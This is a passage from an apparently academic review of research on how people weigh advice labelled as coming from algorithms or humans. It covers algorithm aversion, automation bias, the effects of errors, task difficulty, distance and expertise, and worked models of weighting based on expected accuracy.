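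The AI label also had no significant effect in Vodrahalli and colleagues' model of how much people's answers changed. But they measured change as a rise or fall in a person's certainty about their original answer. If the label made people follow advice more closely, they would become more certain when the advice agreed with them and less certain when it disagreed, and the two effects would partly cancel. The comparison of weights is better evidence because it avoids this problem.

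A further experiment asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy a skin lesion. The advice they received came from a real AI model but was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. They used the advice on 29.7% of questions with the AI label and 29.8% with the human one. With so few participants, however, the estimated effect of the label is too uncertain to rule out a large difference in either direction.

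Both Vodrahalli and colleagues' results and Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis suggest that the label mainly changes whether people ignore, average or adopt advice, rather than how far they move once they have decided to compromise. Himmelstein and Budescu found more complete adoption, while Vodrahalli and colleagues counted compromise and adoption together. People in neither set of data expected humans and machines to be equally accurate, so a difference only in degree would also produce different proportions of these responses.

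A proper test would compare the three responses among people who expect the human and machine advisors to be equally accurate. If each person made one judgement, and 10% adopted advice under the human label and 15% under the machine label, researchers would need about 690 people per label to detect the difference with 80% power.

### An aid as advisor or trigger

Response times can also reveal effects that an average weight of advice misses. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used an air traffic control task in which participants judged whether aircraft were in conflict, sometimes with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. As in other studies of automation, when the aid was right, participants were more accurate than without it, and when it was wrong, they made more errors. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they were slower than on matching decisions without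 an aid. This delay suggests that the wrong advice affected even the people who rejected it.

Loft fitted an evidence accumulation model to the choices and response times. In these models, a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one has enough. The aid's advice might affect how the person uses evidence from the screen, or it might count as evidence itself and push the person directly towards a response. Participants mostly treated the less reliable aid as an advisor. They counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence, which gave it more control over the decision. People who did this more also trusted the aid more.

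This kind of change in process could make automation bias different from ordinary advice-taking. But it occurred between two machines that differed in reliability. If people made the same switch for a colleague who was right 95% of the time, it would be part of how they respond to any very accurate advisor, and calling the advisor a machine would not change the kind of response. Loft compared the aids with people working alone, not with identical advice labeled as human, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether people would make that switch for a human.

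## How errors, difficulty, distance and expertise change the weight

The last of the four tests for a difference in kind is to change a condition, such as the advisor's record or the difficulty of the question, under both a human and a machine label, and check whether the two weights move alike. When the effect of a condition depends on the label, statisticians call it an interaction. Interactions are easy to overinterpret, because even a judge who applies a single rule to every advisor will usually produce them. Suppose a judge always follows the formula for the best weight, assumes independent errors, and believes that the errors have these standard deviations:

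| Situation | Judge's errors | Machine's errors | Person's errors | Weight, machine | Weight, person | Label difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Both advisors have made a bad mistake | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Harder question, for the judge and the person | 20 | 8 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Harder question, for the judge only | 20 | 8 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
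| The judge is an expert | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

After the mistakes, the machine's weight falls by 0.20 and the person's by 0.09, because the judge started with a higher opinion of the machine and ends up with the same opinion of both. In the third row, difficulty raises the machine's weight and leaves the person's unchanged. The judge uses the same rule throughout, so this difference comes only from beliefs about accuracy, even though difficulty seems to matter under just one label.

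An interaction is therefore evidence of a second process only if expected accuracy can't explain it, and few experiments measure expected accuracy. Experiments with small samples can also miss an interaction, because it is a difference between two differences and combines the uncertainty in four averages.

### Seeing an advisor make mistakes

The best-known evidence that people react differently to a machine's errors is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its five studies, 2,367 participants forecast either how well MBA students had done, using their applications, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the studies, participants first saw how forecasts by a statistical model, a human, both or neither had turned out. Everyone then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. The human was another participant in one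 study and the participant making the choice in the rest.

The model was more accurate than the humans in every study. The humans' average error was 15 to 29% larger in forecasts about the students and 90 to 97% larger in the airline rankings. Among participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. People who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to choose it, while seeing the human's forecasts did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

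Participants who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human, and Logg and colleagues point out that these participants either chose the model more often or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues also complain that other researchers cite the paper as evidence of a general aversion to algorithms, when it describes a reaction to seeing algorithms err.

The study with another participant as the alternative, which had 354 people, gives the fairest comparison because self-preference can't affect it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.30 among people who had seen nothing and 2.86 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts, a fall of 0.44. The corresponding figures for the other participant were 3.11 and 2.79, a fall of 0.32. If the people who saw both sets of forecasts are included, the falls average about 0.43 for the model and 0.18 for the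 human. People lost more confidence in the model even though it made smaller mistakes, but they lost some confidence in the human too.

Some of this was probably ordinary disappointment. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, and expected to get 16.7 right themselves. The true figures were 6.0 and 2.2. People who saw the model's forecasts expected it to get 15.2 right, and people who saw how their own forecasts turned out expected to get 8.4. Both expectations were about half as high as those of people with no experience, although the difference in number of states was almost twice as large for the model.

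Expectations don't fully explain people's choices in these studies. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts. In the largest study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked at people who thought the model was closer to perfect than they were. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its forecasts, and 55% if they had. The remaining gap of 8 percentage points could reflect a special intolerance of machine error. It could also reflect a coarse measure, since someone can become less sure of a model and still rate it above themselves, and a small change in belief can be enough to reverse a choice.

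Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, measured how much people used advice in a forecasting task. After bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people generally used human advice more. Participants also felt they had much more in common with the human advisor, although they had no relationship with either advisor.

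Higher initial expectations of the automation could produce this result, as in the table's second row, and so could different expectations about what happens after a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated humans better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people think a person will learn from an error and a machine will repeat it, they should trust the machine's next piece of advice less, even when the two records are identical, because they expect it to be less accurate.

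Prahl followed this experiment with two more for the dissertation, one of which replaced a human advisor with an automated one partway through. Across the dissertation's studies, people were generally less happy to receive advice from automation, thought the advice was of lower quality, and judged automation more harshly after bad advice. These effects were stronger when a machine replaced a human. This may be because replacement leads people to compare the two advisors. In Önkal and colleagues' second study, the label likewise mattered only when people had one advisor of each kind.

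Another possible reason is resentment. Prahl cites research on how layoffs affect the workers who remain, and people who see a machine take over a colleague's role might resent the machine. Resentment is not a belief about accuracy, so it could make reliance on machines different in kind from reliance on humans, but only if people did not react the same way to a human replacement. People may also judge a machine harshly and still give weight to its advice, and Prahl titled the third study "Utilized but Despised".

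### Recovering from one error

A single mistake by an adviser may matter less than the advice that follows it. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people play the manager of a flood-protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, players forecast a river's water level, saw a forecast labelled as coming from "an algorithm" or "an expert", revised their own and learned the true level. The advice was identical under both labels. It was badly wrong in the first round, where following it cost 30% of a player's starting money, and good in the other nine.

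Over the whole game, people gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.40 and the expert 0.31. Between the first and second rounds, just after the error, the change in weight differed by only 0.01 between the two. Between the second and tenth rounds, the algorithm's weight rose by 0.28 more than the expert's, or 0.32 more after adjusting for what people had thought of the advisor beforehand.

The experiment was too small to show that these results contradict Prahl and Van Swol's, although they seem to. The 95% interval for the difference just after the error runs from about −0.27 to 0.28, so a much sharper fall for the algorithm remains possible. The interval for the difference in recovery is about as wide, from about −0.02 to 0.57 before the adjustment and 0.01 to 0.62 after it. Players could also see the advisor's average error over the last 34 periods, which may have helped them recognise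 the first forecast as an exception.

Other evidence on feedback is mixed. Darrah and colleagues found no aversion to an algorithm after showing people that it was imperfect. Love and colleagues found that when a machine became accurate again, participants only partly restored the weight they had given it.

Leffrang and colleagues found no obvious difference in how useful people expected the two advisors to be, but expectations could still explain the faster recovery, because people can expect the same accuracy from two advisors and be surer about one than the other. Suppose a judge expects both to be right 80% of the time, but is only as sure of this as if they had seen 5 earlier answers from the machine and 20 from the person. Each advisor then gets one answer wrong and the next nine right.

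| | Expected accuracy, machine | Expected accuracy, person |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 80% | 80% |
| After one wrong answer | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% | 16 ÷ 21 = 76% |
| After nine right answers | 13 ÷ 15 = 87% | 25 ÷ 30 = 83% |

The machine's advice loses more weight after the error, regains it faster and ends up with more weight than the human's, although the judge learns from both records by the same rule. One process could therefore produce both the sharper fall that Prahl and Van Swol found and the faster recovery that Leffrang and colleagues found. People are plausibly less sure what to expect from a flood-forecasting algorithm than from an expert, because they have met fewer such algorithms. Researchers could test this by asking people how accurate they think an advisor is and how sure they are of that estimate.

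### Harder questions

People generally take more advice when a question is hard, presumably because their own estimates are worse. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested whether difficulty affects reliance on an algorithm and on other people equally. In three preregistered experiments, 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. Each participant saw five hard photographs and five easy ones, each of which was an enlarged corner of a hard one. The advice came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or was "the average guess of 5000 other people".

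In the first experiment, 530 people each saw advice labelled as coming from either a crowd or an algorithm, and the advice was always the true number. The algorithm label raised the weight by 0.11 on average. Hard photographs raised it by about 0.13 under the crowd label and 0.17 under the algorithm label. In the second experiment, 514 people saw both labels. The difference between labels averaged 0.07, but on easy photographs it was small and not statistically significant. Difficulty raised the weight more under the algorithm label than under the crowd label in all three experiments, by 0.036, 0.038 and 0.037.

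Three such similar estimates are persuasive, although the effect is small and each 95% interval starts barely above zero. Difficulty increased both weights, and most of the increase was unrelated to the label.

This pattern could easily arise if people who struggle to count 3,000 people in a photograph assume that others struggle too, and that a trained algorithm struggles less. The label difference should then grow with difficulty, as in the table's third row. If people thought only their own estimates got worse, the difference should shrink instead, as in the fourth. Bogert and colleagues note that in earlier research, difficulty either had no effect on algorithm appreciation or reduced reliance on algorithms. The findings may differ because people's expectations about who will struggle vary by task.

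Confidence in one's own answer can affect whether people choose a model's, even when their confidence in the model stays the same. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, 206 people had seen both their own forecasts and the model's. Some could earn a bonus for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to be within 5. People with the easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were more confident in their own forecasts than those with the harder one (3.20 against 2.67), but both groups were about equally confident in the model's forecasts.

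In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues also varied the quality of the advice by doubling the true number for half the photographs. Bad advice lowered the weight by 0.11 under the crowd label and about 0.15 under the algorithm label. The researchers describe this as a harsher penalty for the algorithm, but the weight was also higher under the algorithm label to begin with, so it had more room to fall. Doubling the true number probably also often moved the advice further from people's first estimates, so some of the fall may be a reaction to distance rather than quality.

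### Advice that is far from the first estimate

Advice far from a judge's estimate suggests that either the judge or the advisor has blundered, and the right weight depends on which of them is more likely to have done so. Suppose the judge thinks a colleague blunders twice as often as the judge does, and a machine half as often. When the advice is close to the estimate and nobody seems to have blundered, the judge gives either advisor a weight of 0.5. When it is far away, the chance that the judge blundered is one in three if the advisor is the colleague and two in three if it is the machine. These chances are also the best weights for the advice if whoever did not blunder is about right. Greater distance therefore lowers the colleague's weight from 0.5 to 0.33 and raises the machine's to 0.67, although the judge reasons the same way about both.

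Studies disagree about whether people give human advice less weight when it is further from their own opinion. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reviews early studies, including Yaniv's, in which they did. If people reject very distant advice, they should move fewer units towards it than towards moderately distant advice. Schultze and others looked for this reversal in six experiments in 2015 and did not find it. People kept moving further towards the advice as the distance grew, usually in proportion to it.

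Pálfi and colleagues ran a similar test with a machine advisor. They gave 157 British general practitioners descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients and asked how many out of 100 such patients would have colorectal cancer. The doctors then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator built from British patient records, and could revise their own.

The average weight was 0.54, one of the highest in the literature, but only 12% of weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. The doctors ignored the calculator in 29% of cases and adopted its figure in 27%. Pálfi and colleagues say the doctors adopted advice two to three times as often as people in earlier studies. They suggest this may be because the advice came from an evidence-based algorithm, but doctors who volunteer for a study of algorithms may also be unusually open to them.

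The doctors moved towards the calculator's figure even when it was far from their own. When the two figures were close, each extra point of distance moved the doctors about 0.78 of a point further. By a distance of 50 points, each extra point moved them about 0.6 of a point further. The curve of movement against distance flattens slightly but keeps rising across the possible range, so it resembles the 2015 results for human advice. In an earlier interview study that Pálfi and colleagues cite, experienced doctors claimed that they ignored a risk calculator when it conflicted with their own judgement.

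The averages reported by Pálfi and colleagues suggest that the doctors tended to give distant advice more weight, although the researchers interpret the flattening as the familiar fall in weight with distance. On average, the doctors started 16.5 points from the calculator's estimate and moved 10.2 points towards it, or 62% of the way. Distant advice counts for more in this figure than in the average weight of 0.54, so the figure could be higher only if weight tended to rise with distance. The doctors may often have seen no reason to change an estimate of 5% when the calculator gave 4%, but taken a gap of 30 points as a sign that they might have made a mistake themselves.

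No group was told that the advice came from a human, so nobody knows whether these doctors would have moved as far towards a specialist's estimate. Similar curves in different experiments are consistent with people using one process to weigh advice from humans and machines. Even if distance had opposite effects on the weight of human and machine advice, researchers would need to know which advisor people thought more likely to blunder before they could infer two processes.

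### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts about events in 2016 and 2017. The forecasts concerned Tesla's sales of electric cars, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and when Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The human advice on the forecasts was the average from a forecasting tournament, a more impressive source than "another participant".

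The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, and the label made less difference to them. Pálfi and colleagues put the professionals' average weights at 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the task and the label. The statistical evidence that the two groups responded differently to the label is fairly weak (p = 0.025).

One process would produce a smaller label difference among judges who trust themselves more, as in the table's last row, because the weights have less room to differ when people give every advisor a low weight. Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis suggests that the average may also hide an effect on how often the professionals adopted advice.

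The professionals also discounted advice on tasks outside their field, which is harder to explain. Their experience might justify discounting advice on the sanctions forecast, but it is unlikely to make them better at guessing a stranger's weight or Tesla's sales. Perhaps confidence in one area carries over to others. Or the cause may not be expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half the online group, and the professionals were older on average. They also did not forecast especially often at work, rating their frequency at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.3 for the online group.

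Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. The professionals and the online group forecast about equally well when the advice was labeled as human, but the online group did better when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. There were only three forecasts, so this result depends heavily on how particular events turned out. For example, the advice put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and they happened a few days before the deadline, so people who ignored the advice may well have done better on that question.

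Expertise does not always make people resist machines. Pálfi and colleagues' doctors gave the calculator more than half the weight on a problem in their own field. They had reason to think that a calculator based on millions of patients used information they lacked, while the security professionals knew only that their advice came from "an algorithm". Skill at the task may matter less than professional identity or general confidence. In Bogert and colleagues' experiments, people's skill at counting crowds made no significant difference to how they responded to the label.

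### Stated accuracy and the purpose of an estimate

Researchers can also change what people expect by telling them how accurate each advisor is. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) tried this with 410 online workers, who stood in for managers who value assets. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value, then received a lower estimate from either an estate agent or an online valuation algorithm. Half read that 90% of the advisor's valuations were accurate to within $5,000. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, while others were reporting its value on a loan application, where a lender might question the figure.

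| Purpose | Advisor | Weight, no accuracy rate | Weight, 90% accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | Estate agent | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Deciding whether to sell | Algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application | Estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Loan application | Algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |

For people deciding whether to sell, the accuracy rate raised both weights by about the same amount. For people filling in a loan application, it raised the agent's weight by 0.21 and barely changed the algorithm's. The algorithm's weight was higher than the agent's without the accuracy rate but lower with it, so no change of scale could remove this interaction.

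Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect to justify a figure examine the advisor more critically, and that seeing "90%" then reminds them that the algorithm makes mistakes. The accuracy rate made the agent seem more credible to people filling in the loan application, which partly explained why they gave the agent's advice more weight. The rate had no such effect for the algorithm.

A simpler explanation is that people may already have expected the algorithm to be about 90% accurate and the agent to be worse, so the accuracy rate told them something new only about the agent. Both weights should then end up about equal. The agent's final lead of 0.09 is consistent with this, since its 95% interval is roughly −0.02 to 0.20. Pálfi and colleagues, whose doctors mostly thought well of such calculators already, also found no clear effect when they told half of them how QCancer worked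 and how well it had performed.

But expected accuracy does not easily explain the weights in the column for people who saw no accuracy rate. They gave the algorithm a weight of 0.53 when deciding whether to sell and 0.72 on a loan application, but gave the agent 0.58 both times. The house and the algorithm were the same, and having a lender read the valuation would not make it more accurate. People may have relied more on the algorithm for the application because its figure was easier to defend.

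A second experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues gives this idea some support. They asked 101 people filling in the loan application to choose between the two advisors. When asked for an "objective" estimate, 54% preferred the algorithm, compared with 37% when asked for an "accurate" one. Participants also thought humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error.

A condition that changes the weight under only one label, for reasons unrelated to accuracy, counts as evidence under the fourth test, but the evidence here is weak. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted the difference between the two purposes, and the 95% interval for how much more the purpose affected the weight given to the algorithm than to the agent runs from about 0 to 0.38. If people gave an independent surveyor the same extra weight on a loan application, they would be responding to a reputation for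 impartiality, which some humans share with machines.
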